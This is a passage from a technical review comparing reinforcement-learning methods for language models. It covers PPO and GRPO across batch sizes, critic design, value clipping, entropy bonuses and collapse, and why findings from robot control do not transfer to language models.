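| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
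| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO led or tied every PPO variant, counting differences of less than two standard errors as ties, but it clearly beat only the variant that relied most on the critic. In the terminal tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes and tied it at 2,048.

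Part of PPO's lead at the smallest batches may come from GRPO's small groups. At a batch of 4, GRPO used two responses to each of two prompts, while PPO used one response to each of four prompts. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, both of GRPO's responses get the same reward half the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing. GRPO's groups grew to four responses at a batch of 16 and did not reach 16 responses until a batch of 256.

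Runs with larger batches also used more data. Every mathematics run took 800 policy updates, which means 3,200 responses at a batch size of 4 and about 3.3 million at 4,096. The learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁶ throughout, although a higher one often works with larger batches. The results therefore show which method does better after a fixed number of updates, but not which would do better if the number of responses were fixed and the number of updates varied.

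The mathematics scores are averages over three training seeds. Each terminal score comes from one training run and eight evaluation passes, so its standard error does not include variation between training runs. A lead of almost 6 points is probably real, but the change in the order of the two PPO variants between batch sizes of 128 and 512 could easily be chance.

### Task length and measured gradients

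The two language tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length, so the team varied length alone on two simulated control tasks with small networks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a robot run). Both tasks gave a reward only at the end of the episode.

| Task and PPO variant | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, α = 0.1 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 65,536 |
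| Pendulum, α = 1.5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, α = 0.1 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | PPO's lead ends at 256 |
| HalfCheetah, α = 1.5 | GRPO leads from 16 | PPO still leads at the largest batch | PPO still leads at the largest batch |

Longer episodes mostly delayed GRPO, and PPO stayed competitive for longer when it relied less on the critic. Setting λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping, gave scores within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5, so the critic was useful here even when it served only as a baseline.

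These tasks were small enough for the team to estimate the true gradient directly, using about two million episodes for each policy it examined. As tasks lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. By the formula, an estimate with perfect alignment would need about 600 episodes per batch to reach a cosine of 0.9 at HalfCheetah's lower noise scale and about 17,000 at its higher one.

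The cosine formula fitted well, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. PPO's alignment in HalfCheetah was always lower than GRPO's, as the explanation requires, but PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic worsened both alignment and noise scale. The team's only gradient check for language models was a small one on how group size affects gradients in mathematics, so the explanation of the crossover in language models is an extrapolation. The optimizer, stale responses and averaging over tokens all weaken the link between gradient direction and progress in language-model runs.

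### The cost of a critic

When responses take a lot of compute to generate, a critic can save more compute than it uses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 at a batch size of 128 scored about the same as GRPO at 512 (33.8 and 32.9) and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. PPO's figure excludes the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. A developer who needed only one run would use about 141 GPU-hours in total, still less than half of what GRPO used.

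At a batch of 2,048 the ranking reversed, and GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18 to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO had the highest average score at a batch of 1,024, and no larger run improved on it. The GPU-hours are estimates that assume an efficient program and exclude idle time. They also exclude the processors that run the agents' commands. Use of these processors grows with the number of responses, so including them would favour small batches further.

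### Critics that see the answer

The critics in these language model runs were privileged, meaning they received information that the policy did not. In mathematics this included the reference answer and a solution, and in the terminal tasks it included the grading tests and the target state. Using a privileged critic is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. Hidden information about the prompt also does not bias the baseline, as long as it does not depend on which token the policy samples next.

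The Scale AI team tested the effect in mathematics at α = 1.5. The two critics were nearly identical near the start of a response, but at the last token the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the ordinary one 53%. Accuracy on validation problems still differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size tested. This makes sense because knowing the correct answer helps the critic most after the response has given its own answer, when little is left to generate. The final reward also has a weight of at least 0.51 at this α, which limits how much a better critic could change the advantages. The team did not run this comparison for α = 0.1 or for terminal agents, where seeing the tests may matter more.

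Qi, Zhou and Lee found a larger effect in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026). When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems, giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning and raised accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions helped modestly, although only 7,300 of the problems had one. On a small training set, the same information made AIME accuracy rise faster but also peak and decline earlier. On open-ended prompts that a language model graded against a written rubric, giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

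### Bounded predictions and unscaled advantages

That paper's recipe, BPCO, generates a single response per prompt and can optionally use privileged information. Qi and colleagues developed it on 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach nearly full reward on such a set, so failure suggests a problem with the algorithm rather than the model. Training ran for 1,500 rounds and used about 1,050 responses per problem, which makes this a severe test of stability and overfitting.

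They changed one part at a time and usually kept the earlier changes:

| Change | Result on the small set |
|---|---|
| Clip on the change in probability instead of the ratio, at λ = 1 | Ordinary PPO collapsed, the new version stayed stable |
| Lower λ to 0.99, as a stress test | Unstable again |
| Bound the critic's output to the range of the reward | Reward approached its maximum |
| Train the critic on the observed reward (λ = 1 for the critic only) | Steadier and faster |
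| Stop whitening the advantages | Similar reward, less overfitting |
| Length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 | Learned faster than λ = 1, overfitted less than 0.99 |

The clipping rule in the first row comes from DPPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It limits the change in a token's probability to a fixed amount. With an illustrative limit of 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.11, and one with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.8. PPO's usual clipping range would stop them at 0.012 and 0.72. The collapse of ordinary PPO shows that λ = 1 does not guarantee stability, even though it prevents the critic from biasing the advantages.

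Bounding the critic's output fixes a simple fault. If rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward must lie between them, but a critic with an ordinary linear output can predict 3 or −2. BPCO passes the raw output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula maps raw outputs of 0, 1, and 10 to 0.5, 0.75, and 0.97. It needs a known reward range, and a KL penalty inside the reward would widen that range.

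Explained variance can also be misleading. In the experiment with the critic's target, explained variance rose almost to 1 with λ = 0.99 for the critic, but policy training remained unstable. The target then consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could match it without predicting the real outcome.

Whitening does harm late in training because, as the policy makes fewer mistakes, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise that remains. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation destabilized the Alibaba runs on easy data for the same reason. On the 40,000 problems, where the policy was still improving, restoring whitening did only slight harm. Removing the bound did more, slowing learning and lowering AIME accuracy.

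Every method used DPPO's clipping and the same number of responses. BPCO outperformed Dr. GRPO on the 40,000 problems. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it did about as well as Dr. GRPO on the base version and better on the other version tested. It also beat a critic baseline that had the repairs from VC-PPO and VAPO and differed from BPCO only in its unbounded output and whitened advantages. Qi and colleagues report the results as curves without a table of scores and do not describe repeated runs, so small gaps are uncertain. They also did not vary the batch size. Their results suggest that the Scale AI comparison, which whitened PPO's advantages, may understate what a critic can do.

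### Truncated responses and noisy prompts

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) traced PPO's instability to which responses the critic learns from and how much each one counts. Their main PPO runs used λ = 1. Like DAPO's developers, they considered filtering out responses that reach the length limit. In PPO, this filter can apply to the policy's update, the critic's update or both.

Filtering truncated responses out of both the critic's and the policy's training changes the objective. The critic learns the average reward of completed responses, and the policy maximizes average reward among responses that finish. Suppose one strategy finishes 90% of the time with an average reward of 0.5, and another finishes 20% of the time with an average of 0.8. If unfinished responses earn zero reward, the first strategy averages 0.45 overall and the second 0.16, but the filtered objective is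 higher for the second. In a run on open-ended programming problems, the share of truncated responses approached 100% while the reward of completed ones rose.

EasyPPO filters truncated responses out of the policy's update but still trains the critic on them, so the critic's predictions fall when truncation becomes common. A completed response of ordinary quality then scores above the prediction and gets a positive advantage, which encourages the policy to finish its responses. This was the most stable of the three options, although one run's reward still dropped suddenly near step 160.

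The second change concerns prompts whose rewards vary widely. For a prediction $V$ and a reward $R$, the critic's average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - R)^2\big] = \big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

As the critic improves, its squared error on each prompt falls toward the variance of that prompt's rewards. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, an accurate critic still has 36 times the squared error on the first, and that prompt dominates its updates. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, and set a minimum for the divisor so that prompts with identical rewards don't get unlimited weight. This division doesn't change the best prediction for each prompt, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the policy's objective.

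EasyPPO also splits the critic's batch into four minibatches. Training code usually caps the overall size of each gradient, so one extreme response shrinks the contribution of everything else in its minibatch. With four minibatches, an extreme response affects only a quarter of the responses, but each step is noisier. Training was stable with or without the split when weighting by standard deviation was used, but without that weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

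The table gives each method's best validation score. FrontierCS consists of programming problems with graded scores, and Search-R1 consists of questions that the model answers using a search tool. The critic in HL-Gauss PPO predicts a distribution over possible rewards.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering for the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
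| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The margins are small. The 1.46-point lead on AIME is less than half a problem out of 30, and each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run. The evidence for stability is stronger. In three runs per method on FrontierCS, EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with filtering applied only to the policy collapsed in two. The VAPO baseline ran without its loss on correct answers and with 512 responses per round instead of the original 8,192, so its low scores are weak evidence about the original recipe.

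Zhou and colleagues did not compare EasyPPO with GRPO. Their method also needs 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate the standard deviations, so, unlike BPCO, it cannot train on one response per prompt.

### Value clipping

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested value clipping by itself. Kazemnejad et al. and Zhou et al. both fixed the clipping range at 0.2, the Scale AI team left value clipping out, and Qi et al. do not discuss it. The earlier evidence is no clearer, because Zheng et al. changed value clipping together with other operations and Ahmadian et al. removed it together with policy clipping.

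The EasyPPO experiments come closest to testing value clipping, though they were not designed to. Value clipping could not take effect in the PPO baselines, which took one critic step per batch, but it could from the second of EasyPPO's four steps. The comparison between one and four minibatches may therefore include an effect of value clipping that nobody measured. The clipping range was also not comparable across tasks, because rewards ran from −1 to 1 in mathematics and from 0 to 1 elsewhere.

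The Scale AI runs show that PPO can work well without value clipping, but they took at most two critic steps per round, so clipping would have had little effect. A fair test would compare runs with and without value clipping, using several critic steps per round. BPCO's bound could be a third condition, since it also prevents extreme predictions but, unlike value clipping, lets a prediction move any distance within the reward range in one round.

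## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep responses diverse

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on fewer and fewer tokens, until repeated attempts at a problem are nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of identical responses. PPO's original remedy was the entropy bonus, but the bonus has proved hard to control on language models.

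### How a bonus acts on a large vocabulary

Entropy is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, so a 90–10 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has 0.69. The gradient of the entropy $S$ with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_v} = -p_v\,(\log p_v + S)$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability. In the 90–10 case, this is 0.20 for the rarer token and −0.20 for the more common one, so the bonus moves them toward an even split.

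With a full vocabulary, it is easier to raise entropy by shifting some probability to unsuitable tokens. If two sensible tokens have 50% each, moving 10% of the total probability evenly to 50,000 unsuitable tokens raises the entropy from 0.69 to 2.03. This gain is more than three times as large as that from evening out a 90–10 split between two tokens.

The reward opposes this only to the extent that unsuitable tokens lead to failure, and a model can often recover from one odd word in a long response. Consider a single token choice with everything else fixed. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is its expected reward. If each of $N$ unsuitable tokens lowers the expected reward by $c$, together they are as likely as one good token when

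$$N e^{-c/\alpha} = 1, \quad \text{or} \quad c = \alpha \log N$$

For 50,000 tokens and a coefficient of 0.001, that loss of reward is 0.011. If an unsuitable token lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, the best policy under this objective gives such tokens 69% of the probability in total. If it lowers the chance by two points, they get 0.01%. A small change in the coefficient or the training problems can therefore greatly change how often the policy picks unsuitable tokens.

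A KL penalty is safer than an entropy bonus because the best policy under it also multiplies each token's weight by the reference model's probability. If the reference model assigns unsuitable tokens a total probability of 0.1%, the penalty doesn't push the policy above that.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the entropy bonus's fragility to its effect on the many tokens with near-zero probability, and argues that long responses make the problem worse. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 50-token response has a 95% chance of containing no nonsense, but a 5,000-token response has less than a 1% chance.

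### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an entropy bonus on models that DeepSeek had already trained to write long reasoning. The training used a version of GRPO with verifiable rewards. In an early comparison, a bonus coefficient of 0.005 preserved more entropy than 0.001 and gave better test scores.

The team then tried five coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model that had completed a first stage of training. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner at higher coefficients. None of the five worked, but the team tried nothing between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Entropy also depended on the training data. With a coefficient of 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, it fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose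 steadily on another.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similarly narrow range of usable entropy-bonus coefficients on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced entropy collapse, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training.

He and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient during training:

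$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } S_k \le S_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } S_k < S_{\text{target}} \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } S_k > S_{\text{target}} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_k$ is the policy's entropy at step $k$. They set the target to 0.2 and $\Delta$ to 0.005, and started $c$ at zero. If entropy stays at 0.15 for the first three steps, the coefficient goes from 0 to 0.005 to 0.010. A coefficient of 0.005 is already ten times the lowest fixed coefficient that ended in collapse, but the trainer switches the bonus off as soon as entropy rises above the target.

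With four updates per batch and no bonus, entropy quickly fell very low and test scores stopped improving consistently. Adaptive control prevented this and raised the scores, but entropy remained unstable, and the team recommends the method only for one or two updates per batch. They suspected that the bonus was raising the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary.

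Taking one update per batch also prevented early collapse, without any bonus. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.2% and 54.6% for the released model of the same size, which trained with adaptive control. The runs differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that a bonus adds little when responses are fresh. Runs with smaller batches and one update per batch did not collapse either, so the age of the responses is a more likely cause of collapse than noisier gradients.

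*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compares GRPO runs without an entropy bonus, with a standard bonus, and with AEnt, a bonus that adapts its coefficient and measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens. After about 175 steps, entropy was nearly gone without a bonus and fluctuated drastically with the standard one. Test scores in both runs levelled off around that point, while AEnt's continued to rise. Because AEnt changes both the coefficient and the set of tokens, its lead over the standard bonus doesn't show which change matters more.

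### The fitted relation between entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple formula for how a model's score $R$ depends on its entropy $H$ during training:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives $b - a$, which acts as a ceiling on the score. According to an online summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the team fitted it to eleven models from four families, trained with GRPO, REINFORCE and another algorithm called PRIME, all without a KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The two percentages are close because $e^H$ is roughly $1 + H$ when entropy is low, so the formula is almost a straight line.

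The formula describes training without any method to keep entropy from falling, and in that setting it could help a developer forecast when progress will stop. It doesn't establish that losing entropy improves the score. Entropy and the score both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other.

Jin and colleagues tested this more directly by using an adaptive bonus to hold the policy's entropy near 0.366, its value before training. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, though it could hardly have improved if the formula described cause and effect. A run without a bonus reached 45.0%, and its entropy fell to 0.018.

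Higher entropy does not reliably improve scores either. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) finds that performance is best at intermediate entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that they rank differently by accuracy than by entropy. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500.

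### High-covariance tokens

The entropy gradient also shows which updates cause the collapse. If a small step of size $\eta$ moves each token's logit in proportion to its advantage $A_v$, the change in entropy is

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta \sum_v p_v\,(\log p_v + S)\,A_v = -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log p,\, A)$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have the higher advantages. In the 90–10 example, advantages of 0.1 for the common token and −0.9 for the rare one change entropy by −0.20$\eta$. Reversing the signs gives +0.20$\eta$. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate distorts the real change because it relies on an unreasonable assumption that states are equivalent.

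Cui and colleagues used the covariance to select a few tokens to treat differently. Their first method, Clip-Cov, removes the gradient from a small random sample of high-covariance tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original sampling rate as 0.02% of all tokens. The second, KL-Cov, keeps the gradient but adds a KL penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) explains that this penalty measures the change from the policy that generated the responses, so unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it does not tie the policy to its starting point.

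verl's *Recipe*, the method's page in the documentation of an open-source training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained 15.0 points on AIME 2024.

### The alternatives side by side

Jin and colleagues compared most of these methods in one program. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's math problems without a KL penalty, generating 16 responses to each of 256 prompts per batch. All rows below except the second appear to use four updates per batch. The third and fourth columns show averages over the five math benchmarks, and the last shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

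| Method | Final entropy | Correct per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) | Coding, correct per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Upper clipping bound of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
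| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
| Random removal of some positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 8.8 |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 30, but accuracy per attempt differs by only 2.3 points. Preserving entropy did more to raise the share of problems solved at least once. A single AIME problem changes the average share by 0.67 points, so small gaps are weak evidence, but the much larger MATH-500 shows the same pattern. Before training, the model solved 95.6% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO with four updates lowered that share to 90.8%, while Clip-Cov finished at 95.8% and GRPO with one update at 96.8%. A developer who will sample many solutions and check them has more reason to preserve entropy than one who will use a single answer.

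On the coding problems, every method that preserved entropy did worse than GRPO with four updates. The models trained only on mathematics, and the evaluation sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. A high-entropy policy might do better at a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards its most likely tokens.

Removing randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens gave nearly the same accuracy per attempt as Clip-Cov, so selecting tokens by covariance may not be necessary. Jin and colleagues argue that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse because they raise the probability of sampled tokens, most of which were already likely. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left entropy at 0.88 but lowered accuracy to 42.7%.

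Raising the upper clipping bound is the simplest substitute for an entropy bonus, but it needs tuning too. DAPO gained two points by raising the bound to 1.28. With four updates per batch, He and colleagues got better scores at 1.25 and 1.265, but at 1.28 entropy rose sharply and performance didn't improve. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that a raised bound prevents entropy collapse but doesn't keep performance from stalling later.

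Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that a higher bound also gives common tokens more room. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 under the usual bound and to 1 under DAPO's. Their method makes the width of the clipping band proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the token's old probability. With their example setting, a token at 0.8 can rise to about 0.93, and one at 0.01 can rise to 0.024, compared with 0.012 under the usual bound.

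*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that removing the upper clipping bound raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. Jin and colleagues removed both bounds and kept an accuracy of 45.0%, without the instability that Zhang and colleagues saw on Countdown.

There is less evidence on whether an ordinary KL penalty can substitute for an entropy bonus. He et al. tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in a second stage of training. It pulled the policy back toward the original model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve significantly. The runs with and without the penalty both used the adaptive bonus, so the test shows that adding the penalty was harmful but does not show how it would work in place of the bonus. Jin et al. did not include a KL penalty in their comparison.

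Most of these comparisons seem to rest on one training run per setting, and a method can fail late in training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, but its 7-billion-parameter run fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses had grown to the length limit and nearly all failed, so there was little difference in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov worked better in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on training a search agent. Earlier attempts to control entropy had failed, but with Clip-Cov it settled into a band that declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

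### Targeted bonuses and chat models

Some 2026 studies find entropy terms useful when they apply to only part of training. *Policy Split* (2026) trains a model with a normal mode and a separate high-entropy mode for exploration. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, applying the same entropy term to the normal mode lowered scores, whether it encouraged high or low entropy. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) encourages entropy on difficult questions and also penalizes length. A strong length penalty could cancel the benefit of the entropy term, although accuracy stayed close to the base model's. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses and concludes that the importance of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

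There is much less evidence for chat models trained on human preferences. One of the few direct tests is still the 2023 PPO-max comparison, in which an entropy bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty. The reasoning experiments are a poor substitute because someone who reads one chat response gains little from a policy that solves more problems in 64 attempts. A learned reward model may also give high scores to odd text that an answer checker would reject, which would make a bonus riskier. Chat recipes usually include a KL penalty, which already rewards entropy. Measuring what a separate bonus adds would therefore require varying the two coefficients independently and measuring both the quality and the variety of the responses.

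## Why a result from one setting fails in another

PPO's default settings came from simulated robots and video games, so the first results that failed to transfer were those from robot control. Later failures came from differences between language model experiments, and some apparent disagreements are only noise.

### From robot control to language

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine features of OpenAI's standard PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. They tested four of them (value clipping, reward scaling, the networks' initial weights and a falling learning rate) in all 16 on-off combinations. For each combination, they searched over learning rates and used five random seeds on two simulated walking robots. Value clipping had no significant effect. Each of the other three did, and the best scores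 required all three.

They also compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, which directly limits the KL divergence of each update. On a hopping robot, the code-level features raised PPO's score from 2,142 to 2,513 and TRPO's from 2,043 to 2,466. Switching between the two algorithms changed the score by less than 100 points.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks to examine over 50 design choices. They varied related choices together at random, because testing one choice while fixing the others can mislead when choices interact. For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a developer could expect from trying 20 random configurations of the related choices.

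| Choice | Robot control | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling rewards or the critic's targets | Large effect, harmful on one task | Reward scaling had no visible effect in the PPO-max tests |
| Value clipping | Not needed in one study, harmful in the other | No clear test of it alone |
| Advantage normalization | Little effect | Helped when successes were rare, did harm late in training |
| λ | 0.9 worked on every task | 1 is safer for long reasoning |
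| Several passes over each batch | Crucial | Many passes can cause collapse |
| KL penalty | No clear benefit on four of five tasks | Important with a learned reward |

The findings on λ, repeated passes and the KL penalty reversed in language models. For the KL penalty, the comparison is only partly fair, because a robot controller has no pretrained model to stay close to. The robot study instead measured distance from the previous policy or from a fixed normal distribution.

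The reversal for λ reflects how often rewards arrive, not episode length alone. The robot episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, as long as many written solutions, but the robots received a reward at every step. The ten or so steps that λ = 0.9 covers therefore contain real rewards, while ten tokens in the middle of a response contain only KL penalties and the critic's predictions.

Reward scaling probably mattered more for robots than for language models because robots' returns grow so much during training. A walking robot's score can rise from near zero to over 3,000, so the critic has to predict much larger values as training goes on. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that normalization helps by changing how fast the critic learns. When a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scale of the reward stays fixed.

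### Starting model and type of reward

The starting policy determines how much reinforcement learning can add. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published models under one standardized setup. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH-500 from 51.7% to 73.5%. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size started at 84.9%, and nine models trained from it scored between 84.1% and 87.9%. A useful part of the algorithm could therefore add many points in the first case and hardly any in the second.

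The same change can also help one starting model and hurt another. In the Alibaba experiments, raising the upper clipping bound helped aligned models, whose token choices had become less varied, but sometimes hurt base models.

Results also depend on the type of reward, because a policy can exploit a learned reward model far more easily than an answer checker. This is probably why PPO-max kept the KL penalty and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped it.

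### Response length, stale responses and batch size

Small effects per token compound over a long response. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.07 at the first token of a 53-token summary, and the N+ summarization runs succeeded with this λ. In a 1,200-token response, the weight at the first token is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, and response length collapsed when Open-Reasoner-Zero used the same λ.

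Taking more updates per batch lets the model learn more from each response, but the responses become stale as the policy changes. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored each run by its average performance over a fixed number of simulator steps, which favours settings that learn quickly from few samples. A long language model run has more time to become unstable. In the experiments with the clipping-free penalty, GRPO failed at 16 passes over each batch. The number of updates per batch also determines whether clipping can have any effect, which helps explain why studies of clipping disagree.

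One finding about stale data held in both settings. The robot study got its best results by recomputing advantages before each pass, and the Tülu 2 team fixed a severe instability by recomputing the critic's predictions and the old probabilities before each step.

Changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of methods because a larger batch reduces noise but not bias, as in the comparison of critics and group averages in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

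### Parts that do the same job

Removing a part may do no harm if another part does the same job. Colletti and Holzinger (*KLip-PPO*, 2026) prove that a KL penalty can exactly reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipped objective if its coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged and $-\rho_t \hat A_t$ where clipping removes it. For a sample where clipping removes the gradient, with a ratio $\rho_t$ of 1.3 and an advantage $\hat A_t$ of 1, the coefficient is −1.3 and the effective advantage is 1 + (−1.3)/1.3 = 0.

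The proof uses a coefficient chosen to cancel the gradient, so it doesn't show that an ordinary penalty with one fixed coefficient works equally well. The penalty in the proof also measures distance from the policy that generated the data, not from the reference model. Still, the proof makes it plausible that a run with one kind of restraint needs the other less.

The following invented scores show how such an overlap can mislead an ablation:

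| Invented scores | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 60 | 60 |
| Without KL penalty | 59 | 20 |

A team that starts with both parts and removes one at a time finds that removing clipping doesn't change the score and removing the penalty lowers it by one point. The team could reasonably decide to drop both, but the score would then fall to 20. A team that never used the penalty finds that clipping adds 39 points. Both teams measured correctly, but the first tested clipping only with the penalty and the second only without it.

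The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

$$(60 - 60) - (59 - 20) = -39$$

Estimating the interaction requires all four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the interaction has a standard deviation of $2s$. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference therefore takes twice as many runs of each version.

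Zhang and colleagues' results on Countdown resemble this table. An objective without clipping needed a strong KL penalty, while ordinary GRPO trained stably without one. The match is imperfect because the unclipped objective also lacked the importance ratio.

Two robot studies also got different results from value normalization. In the Google experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing the critic's targets hurt performance on one walking robot, although Engstrom's team had found that a form of value normalization helped on it. Andrychowicz's team had switched off value clipping for this test, and suggested that this could explain the difference. PPO-max's developers likewise found that the effect of value clipping depended on which normalization was used with it.

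Engstrom and colleagues could run all 16 combinations because their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units. A language model team usually can't run that many, but it can run all four combinations of two parts whose effects seem likely to overlap.

### Unequal tuning

When Schulman's team removed clipping in 2017 and kept the other settings fixed, the average score fell below that of a random policy. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, and much of the disadvantage disappeared.

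| Robot task | PPO score | Tuned score without clipping | PPO learning rate | Learning rate without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

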